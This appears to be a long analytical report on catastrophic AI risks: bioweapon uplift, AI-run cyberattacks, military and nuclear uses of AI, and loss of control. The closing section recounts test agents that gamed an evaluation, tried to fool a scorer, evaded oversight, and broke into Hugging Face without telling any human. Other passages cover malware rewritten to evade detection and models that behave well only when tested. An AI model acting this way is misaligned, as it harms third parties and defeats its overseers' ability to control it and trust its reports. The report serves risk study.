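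*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models attacks by lone individuals. In its scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The centre's summary of the paper gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average toll of 1.4 million per epidemic in the paper and 2 million in the summary.

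On these numbers, AI-assisted bioterrorism could rank first for someone who counts expected deaths over the next decade. But an epidemic that kills 2 million people would have to be 600 times deadlier to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To prioritise bioterrorism, someone who counts only threats to civilisation would need to argue that AI will help attackers create something much worse than the pathogens we know.

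### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic tests its models for this further step. It labels models CB-1 if they can help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if they can help make new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it put Claude Opus 5 in the same category.

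Outsiders can only partly check such findings. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, says the question for CB-2 is whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-funded team would need. It notes that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on evaluations by people, which are harder to repeat than automated tests.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI instead had two leading experts in pandemic science question a version without safeguards, using open-ended prompts like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might try (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). They found that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats. This is mildly reassuring about amateurs, but it doesn't show what a specialist with precise questions could get from the model.

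The known attempts at biological misuse also involve trained people. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found five cases in 2026 in which researchers used Claude for work that could also help to develop weapons. The company banned the accounts. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before their release, saw "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in them, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases don't show that anyone made a weapon, but they suggest that focusing on lone amateurs may mean overlooking the people AI helps most.

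### Computer crime

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for computer crime. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, with AI carrying out most of the operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this method has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including criminals and lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while AI agents did much of the searching, breaking in and copying.

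In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another case, an extortionist, with AI agents doing nearly all the work, broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

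Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This sample still leaves out people Anthropic didn't catch and users of other companies' models.

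The strongest models can do more than these criminals have done. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute published tests on simulated networks, which The Next Web described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With its cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra broke into targets through their suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the figures reflect the models' tendency to exceed their instructions as well as their skill.

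OpenAI blocks advanced cyber requests in the public version of Astra. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The crimes in its 2026 report therefore show what attackers could do with weaker models.

But nearly all of these crimes were theft, spying or extortion. The closest any of Anthropic's cases came to physical danger was when criminals claimed they could control the current in home car chargers. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and they have good reason to avoid the police response that mass murder would bring. Attacks on hospitals, water or power could still kill many people, perhaps without the criminals intending it. So the cyber evidence clearly shows that AI can do skilled work for attackers, but only weakly suggests that those attackers will cause mass death.

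### When attack outruns defence

Defenders can use the same models. CeSIA's textbook points out that AI should in theory help them more than it helps attackers, because a system without flaws can't be broken into. In practice, an attacker needs only one flaw, and many organisations neglect even basic security.

In cyberattacks, much depends on whether AI saves attackers more time than it saves defenders. Suppose hospitals take 30 days to install the patch for a newly announced software flaw, and criminals take 20 days to learn to exploit it. The hospitals are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. If AI also helps the hospitals install the patch within five days, the exposure shrinks to four days, fewer than without AI. Giving defenders a new model before the public gets it can help, provided they use the time to find and fix flaws.

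Attackers have a larger natural advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. CeSIA cites estimates that a new virus might cost about $100,000 to develop and a vaccine more than $1 billion. Engineers can send a software fix to millions of computers in hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. AI can speed up vaccine design, but it helps less with the later steps. The cost comparison slightly overstates the problem, because some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and early outbreak detection, work against many pathogens at once.

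Governments have begun to strengthen these defences. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but biosecurity experts gave them only qualified praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

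### How long the open-weight lag lasts

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, an attacker can avoid all of these controls. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a private model and the release of a downloadable one that matches it, and it limits how long society has to prepare other defences.

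Suppose a private model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it nine months later. If the developer takes two months to discover the ability, seven months remain before the open-weight model catches up. A DNA screening law that is started at that point and takes a year to come into force would arrive five months late. Stealing a model's weights would shorten the nine-month lag, and so would distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's September report includes an illicit case of distillation involving its strongest models.

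Open-weight models may be only a short way behind private models in biology. For bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded AI answers to one difficult but legitimate question about clinical research. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5, a private model released in July 2026, scored 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one judge can't establish how far behind open-weight models are. But the leading companies tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. If open-weight models now match Claude Opus 5 in biology, they have probably passed the level that prompted those safeguards.

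Safeguards on private models can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology prompt on different days. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57%. That change made the model more useful to honest researchers, but it also shows that we can't know from a test at launch how the safeguards will behave months later.

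The Forecasting Research Institute's most hopeful estimate, a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, assumed that frontier models would stay private. If governments don't require this, or if the requirement fails, screening DNA orders becomes more important, because it can stop attackers whichever model they used.

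## Could military use of AI cause a catastrophe?

Nine states already have weapons that can kill millions of people, whereas a terrorist would first have to make one. AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe without helping anyone build a new weapon, simply by making a large war more likely or harder to stop. It might do this by making it cheap to kill people, by rushing decisions about nuclear weapons, by exposing those weapons to attack, or by giving a state a reason to strike a rival that is about to pull ahead.

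### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. After someone activates it, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot steers them remotely and decides when to fire. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

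Autonomy makes mass killing easier by reducing the number of people an attack needs. Attacking with 10,000 piloted drones at once takes about 10,000 pilots, any of whom might refuse to fire on a crowd. If the drones find their own targets, a small team can launch them all.

Money and logistics still limit how many people autonomous weapons could kill. Suppose each drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills somebody. Killing 1,000 people would take 10,000 drones and $10 million, which a rich armed group might afford. Killing a million would take ten million drones and $10 billion, along with factories and launch sites that an enemy could find and bomb. Only a state could do that, and it would have other ways to kill a million people. On these invented figures, autonomous weapons could cause terrible massacres but would rarely kill a million people. Cheaper or deadlier drones would change the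 calculation. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit those that target people.

Autonomous weapons could also start a war that nobody ordered. If two drone forces meet and each has instructions to return fire, one sensor error could set off an exchange that spreads before an officer can stop it. Between nuclear powers, that escalation would be far more dangerous than the drones themselves.

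### A warning with no time to check it

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether the warning was real. He called it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

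Nuclear attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real surprise attack would come once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 99% of the alarms would be false. A country survives false alarms if its officers are willing to doubt them and have time to check a second source.

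AI could erode both conditions without anyone giving a machine the power to launch. Suppose one state uses AI to plan and carry out attacks faster. Its rival expects less warning, so it uses AI to combine sensor data and recommend a response. Because the system is nearly always right in exercises, officers gradually stop questioning it. Then it receives inputs unlike its training data and reports an attack with high confidence. The president has a few minutes to decide and no independent evidence.

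The same technology could give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. If analysts need ten minutes to assess a warning and AI can do it in one, a leader has nine more minutes to question the warning. AI could also compare more sources than a human team can, and might have flagged that no Soviet radar confirmed the satellites' report. Whether faster analysis makes war less likely depends on how governments use the time saved. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike will be tempted to launch sooner.

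### Finding hidden weapons

As described earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI might find the hidden weapons a state needs for retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might do this by making the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, or by pinpointing mobile missile launchers on land. The paper adds that AI might also improve missile defences enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

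An attacker would need to find almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons. Suppose the defender keeps ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker will find all ten only 35% of the time. With a 99% chance per submarine, it will find all ten 90% of the time. Since one surviving submarine can destroy many cities, a modest improvement in detection wouldn't make a first strike attractive. The chances may not be independent, however, because a method that finds one submarine would probably find others of the same type. The defender can respond to better detection with quieter vessels and decoys.

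The fear that AI can find submarines could do damage before the technology works. A government unsure whether its submarines are still hidden may put its missiles on higher alert, or let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Both steps make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental launch more likely. The other side can't easily calm this fear, because it can't prove that it is unable to find the submarines.

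### Attacking before a rival wins

A state may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could create the same temptation. A rival that builds it could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

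Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger can also keep the peace. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each power knows that its rivals will sabotage any project that could give it lasting dominance, so none of them attempts one.

The sabotage would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on the project. It might then use hackers or insiders to secretly spoil the training run, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably not be needed.

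They also argue that the builder could not protect itself. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. In their view, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep that position stable, they want states to make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes and accept inspections.

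One important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a dangerous training run can look like an ordinary commercial one from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake once it has happened. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors could check a project without revealing its secrets. But they reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, and MAIM needs much of the information that verifying a moratorium would require.

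A mistaken forecast could therefore start a war. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 20% chance of gaining lasting dominance, which it counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by 10. It would also carry a 10% chance of starting a war, which the government counts as a loss of 90, adding an expected loss of 9. The benefit is slightly larger, so the government goes ahead. If the true chance of dominance was only 5%, sabotage reduced the expected loss by just 2.5 and still added 9. When several rivals are watching, whether an attack happens depends on the most frightened one, much as the least worried developer sets the pace in a race.

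Sabotage may also achieve little. Copies of a model and the knowledge of its engineers would survive the loss of a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their method to Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A state that suffered repeated sabotage would have reason to spread its computers over many sites and hide them, which would make the next attack harder to limit. The state might also treat a missile strike on a data centre as the start of a war, even if the attacker said its aims were limited.

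If MAIM worked, it would slow AI development without a treaty and give safety researchers more time. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept a higher risk of war to gain that time. For someone who doubts that superintelligence is close, MAIM mainly gives nuclear powers a new reason to attack each other.

### Language models in nuclear war games

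Nobody has seen AI advise a government in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept.

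*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a more detailed simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

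In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No player chose any of the eight options for giving ground. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. The deadline games also used different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

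The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games with no deadline, and it lost every one it played against another model. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon might gain no territory and lose several cities.

Models seem less warlike when they have nothing to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five responses to each of 76 crises. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using them most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers. Low rates can add up in a long crisis, though. If two players made 16 independent decisions each, about the average length of Payne's games, a 1.9% chance per decision would lead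 to nuclear use in 46% of games, which is half of Payne's figure. The two studies used different models, but the contest and scoring in Payne's games probably explain part of the gap.

The models' advice is also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to a model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted Rivera's game for one small model and told it to think about ways to de-escalate. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But a sentence of instructions might also make a model more aggressive, and the leader who receives its advice might never see that sentence.

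These games are weak evidence of how commanders would behave. A person who orders a nuclear strike expects real people to die, perhaps including their own family, and needs subordinates who will carry out the order. Payne cites a study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but those experts were also playing a game. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models decide whether to use one. The games are more relevant to an officer who asks a model for options and trusts the answer. Researchers could measure that danger by giving human teams the same crisis with and without AI advice and comparing their decisions.

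### AI in current wars

Armed forces already use AI in combat, but outsiders can seldom tell how much it decides. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anews cautions that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. "Support" could mean anything from summarising reports to suggesting targets. These reports don't show whether AI led to more or fewer mistakes.

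The campaign continued while the US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed who may set limits on military AI. During negotiations for a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI models were too unreliable for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The department said private companies should not be able to constrain military action. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under laws meant to protect military systems from sabotage.

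Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a California judge, Rita Lin, called it "illegal and baseless" in August. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate case about a different rule. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. The ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

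The dispute shows how little one supplier can do to keep AI out of weapons when the buyer can go to another. Anthropic's executives said the blacklisting could cost the company billions of dollars, which gives its competitors a strong reason to accept the department's terms. The department's refusal to accept limits does not prove that it planned to put Claude in charge of armed drones.

### Promises and treaties

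In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea. This promise is easy for leaders to make, because few would want to give that decision away. It also wouldn't stop a president from ordering a launch after an AI system has mistaken a reflection for a missile.

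Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any of the 128 members can block a decision. Russian objections to the procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use, supported a binding protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

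The members agreed that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

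Until there is a new agreement, the ordinary laws of war apply. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Negotiating elsewhere would remove the veto, but a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind some of the largest arms producers.

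Neither the nuclear promise nor the Geneva talks cover sabotage of data centres or AI that tracks submarines. Both dangers would set nuclear powers against each other from the start.

### Should war come first?

The main argument for putting war first is that existing nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people if those who have them decided to use them. A biological attack on that scale would probably require a pathogen worse than any we know, and a loss of control would require AI more capable than today's.

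A sceptic can answer that this has been true for decades and that AI has added little so far. There is no public record of an AI system bringing two nuclear powers close to war, and the war games can't make up for that lack of evidence. On this view, nuclear war may be the greatest danger to humanity but not much of an AI risk.

But even a small change to a very large danger can matter a great deal. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and such a war would kill 500 million people. That is 2.5 million expected deaths a year. If AI raised the chance by a tenth, to 0.55%, it would add 250,000 expected deaths a year, about 20 times the 12,000 in the bioterrorism model described earlier. My figures for war are only an illustration, though, and the bioterrorism model also rests on uncertain assumptions. If AI instead lowered the chance by a tenth, perhaps by exposing false alarms, it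 would prevent the same number of expected deaths. Nobody has shown whether AI raises or lowers the chance of nuclear war, or measured by how much.

AI's effect on civilians in ordinary wars is just as uncertain. A machine doesn't panic or fire to save its own life, and better sensors might help an army avoid hitting a school. But if AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike and helps the army carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

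Anyone who ranks AI-related war first therefore has to argue both that war would be terrible and that AI makes it more likely on balance. The case is most convincing for nuclear decisions, where armed forces may adopt AI to act faster and a single mistake could kill millions. It is weaker for autonomous weapons, which would have to be used in enormous numbers to do comparable harm. For preventive attack, the case depends on whether governments come to believe that a rival is close to superintelligence, a belief that could start a war even if it were false.

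## Is loss of control the larger danger?

Loss of control, unlike a terrorist attack or a war, can happen without anyone deciding to attack. A company with good intentions could build an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, miss the fault in testing, and then find that nobody can correct the system or shut it down.

### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans, understanding how gaining or losing power would affect them. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six claims and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true.

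| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
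| This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives a risk of about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to the three middle claims. Setting each of them to 80% gives a risk of 25%, while halving Carlsmith's figures for them gives 0.6%.

The idea that an AI would seek power rests on instrumental convergence, introduced earlier, and doesn't assume ambition or malice. Computing power, money and access to other systems help with almost any task, and an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off or changes its goal. Even an ordinary goal such as passing a test can therefore give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid correction.

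*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's argument, includes the condition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. This would make it harder for developers to find a wrong goal in testing, because a system that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous goal. If a dangerous model would pass the safety tests only 5% of the time and a safe one would always pass, a pass reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model can recognise the tests and always passes them, the chance stays at 10%, however many such tests the developer runs.

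Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its goals, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, yet produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up pursuing something that coincided with helpfulness only during training. It could kill people without hating them, by using the resources they live on.

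The comparison with evolution has limits, because developers can inspect their systems, test them for a particular fault and retrain them, which evolution couldn't do with its creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these corrections work only on systems too weak to evade them, and that nobody can practise on a superintelligence first. Their near-certainty is justified only if every kind of correction fails, whereas Carlsmith thinks developers or the rest of society may well succeed.

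### Why some people put it first

People who rank loss of control first usually do so because it may be irreversible. After most disasters, the survivors can change their methods, but if people permanently lose control of AI, they can't try again. A safety method therefore has to work the first time it faces a system that could defeat it, and then keep working. If each generation of AI has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that 20 in a row will be safe is only 82%.

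Good intentions also offer little protection, because a conscientious company can cause the same catastrophe as a reckless one if its methods are faulty. Very few people want to release a deadly pathogen, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, and most of their staff presumably want it to go well.

Both reasons concern the size of the risk and who could cause it. They don't show where extra effort would do the most good. Carlsmith explicitly sets aside the questions of which measures could reduce the risk and how they compare with work on other problems.

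### When AI builds its successors

Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on the possibility that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, would make such a leap more likely and leave less time to find faults. If a company needed four months to discover a serious fault in a new model and built a new generation once a year, it would have eight months to fix the fault before the next generation. If AI systems shortened the cycle to three months, the faulty model would have helped to build its successor before anyone knew about the fault.

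Developers have begun to measure how close AI systems are to automating AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In September OpenAI said that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims come from the companies, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its own models made the ratings behind its figure.

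Even if the 26% is accurate, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the possible speed-up therefore depends on automating the last few tasks that only people can do, so the 26% doesn't mean that research is 26% of the way to running itself. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

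Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects these limits to disappear soon. In May he estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (*Import AI 455*, 2026). He said he reached this conclusion reluctantly, from public information. Anthropic describes the consequences more cautiously in *When AI builds itself*, which says that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems".

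In September Clark joined 21 other researchers in a paper on what governments should do about this. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned of an "intelligence explosion", meaning years of AI progress in a few months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, according to GovAI, but companies could run enough copies of an AI researcher to add the equivalent of millions more. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the group thought AI could largely automate months-long research projects within two years, and that loss of control could at worst lead to human extinction.

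The paper doesn't say that an explosion is certain. According to InfoCom, it acknowledges that shortages of computing hardware could slow progress, some research may be hard to automate, and each further discovery may take more work than the last. The researchers from AI companies signed in a personal capacity. They know the technology well, but their employers benefit when people believe the companies' products are about to become extraordinarily powerful.

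In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord found that runaway growth, in which modelled capability becomes infinite by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time between generations of AI to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If no generation can take less than three months, only four fit. Ord also found that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite by a fixed date, so his result doesn't rule out progress too fast for human oversight.

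Self-improvement increases other risks besides loss of control. According to InfoCom, the September paper warns that it could produce AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks before society can adapt, or turn one company's or country's small lead into a decisive one. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has reason to worry about nearly every AI risk sooner. To put loss of control first, they still have to argue that faster research increases the difficulty of correcting faults more than the difficulty of stopping attacks.

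### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, where each agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, cut off from the internet.

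Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software library. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents assigned one another work, shared tools and set up rules for vetoing risky steps. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments.

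The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. But under their instructions only the intended method would count, and they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. They began several large projects to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped the company's private data would include records from earlier tests, which might reveal how the scorer made its decisions.

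The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems the next day. About 700 took part, including over 90% of those already established on the message board. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once for reasons that METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

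The agents were trying to defeat a check that seems not to have existed. METR understood that OpenAI had never set up a scorer to examine how agents obtained flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had several motives, but understanding or reaching the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60 agents. The evidence comes from the reasoning the agents wrote while they worked, which may not fully describe what caused their behaviour.

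The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One agent acknowledged this but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

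These findings have unusual limits. The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The other attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. METR found that Sol often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

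### Unauthorised actions on the live internet

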